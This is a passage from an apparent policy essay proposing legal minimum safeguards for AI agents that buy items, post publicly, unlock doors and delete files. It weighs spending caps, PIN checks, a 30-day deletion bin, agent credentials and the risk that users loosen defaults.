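The table applies the design to four actions.

| Action | Legal floor | Vendor's starting setting | What the user can change |
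|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something for €20 | A total spending cap that her bank or wallet provider enforces, and a notice from it | Ask | Allow purchases from named shops up to a weekly sum |
| Posting publicly | The owner reads the full text of any post that names a private individual | Draft only | Allow one routine kind of post, such as opening hours |
| Unlocking the front door | A PIN that the lock's own software checks, or equally strong proof | Hand over to the lock's app | Schedule an unlocking in that app, for instance for a cleaner |
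| Deleting a file | A 30-day bin that the agent can't empty | Move the file to the bin and report it | Require a prompt, or empty the bin herself |

The purchase suits the design best because the possible loss can be measured in money. The UK regulator's sandbox has shown that the cap can work. In November 2026, an agent there ordered nine mini pizzas from Papa John's under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank that capped each payment and the monthly total. The agent never received the account's security details. Muse, by contrast, pays with the customer's card, which has no such cap built in, according to Media Drum World. The cap limits what an agent can spend, but it wouldn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong item.

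Public posts are where other people most need a floor, but they are also the hardest actions to write one for. Software would have to decide whether a local councillor is a private individual, and whether "the volunteer who closed my request" identifies someone. A floor would also have failed in the Rathbun case, which most obviously calls for one, because no vendor was in a position to enforce anything on Rathbun's operator.

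Legislators could put the duty on the sites that publish posts, but a site would first have to know that it was dealing with an agent. Agents often log in with their users' credentials, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry short-lived credentials that show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what it may do. That would help a site apply the floor to agents that identify themselves, but someone planning harassment would leave the credentials out.

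The door lock shows the danger of a legal minimum that is too rigid. The rule covers only unlocking, so people can still lock the door by voice. But suppose a woman has fallen in the kitchen and a paramedic is outside. She may be unable to reach her phone or remember a PIN. People who depend on voice control because of a disability would also bear most of the daily effort. The law should therefore require reliable proof that a resident agrees to unlock the door and let vendors find several ways to provide it, such as a fingerprint on a watch or a call to a neighbour with a key.

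An agent ordinarily doesn't need to ask before deleting a file, because the file stays in a bin for 30 days. If the agent clears out old drafts and deletes a tax return by mistake, the owner has that long to notice and recover it. Some users have good reason to want a file gone immediately, such as those who share a computer with an abusive partner, so users must be able to empty the bin themselves. The bin is less help in a shared folder, where a colleague who needs the file that afternoon may not know that anyone has moved it. Notice of the deletion would have to go to everyone who uses the folder.

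The design has other problems. A vendor decides how its software classifies actions, so it could call a public post a "status update" to escape the stricter rule. The vendor or the agent could also tell users every week how much time they would save by loosening their settings. Details such as the 30 days will become outdated, so legislators would need to review the floor regularly, using incident reports like those that Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to file. Users may also respond to a stricter agent by switching to a looser one.

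Requiring extra steps to loosen a default could backfire. A weekly grocery allowance counts as loosening because it lets the agent spend up to a limit without asking. A user put off by the extra steps would keep the prompts and might soon approve them without reading, which could leave her less protected than the allowance would have. Nobody has published a test of this. A vendor could run one by giving some new users an easy way to set an allowance and others a slow one, then counting the wrong purchases each group's agents completed over six months.
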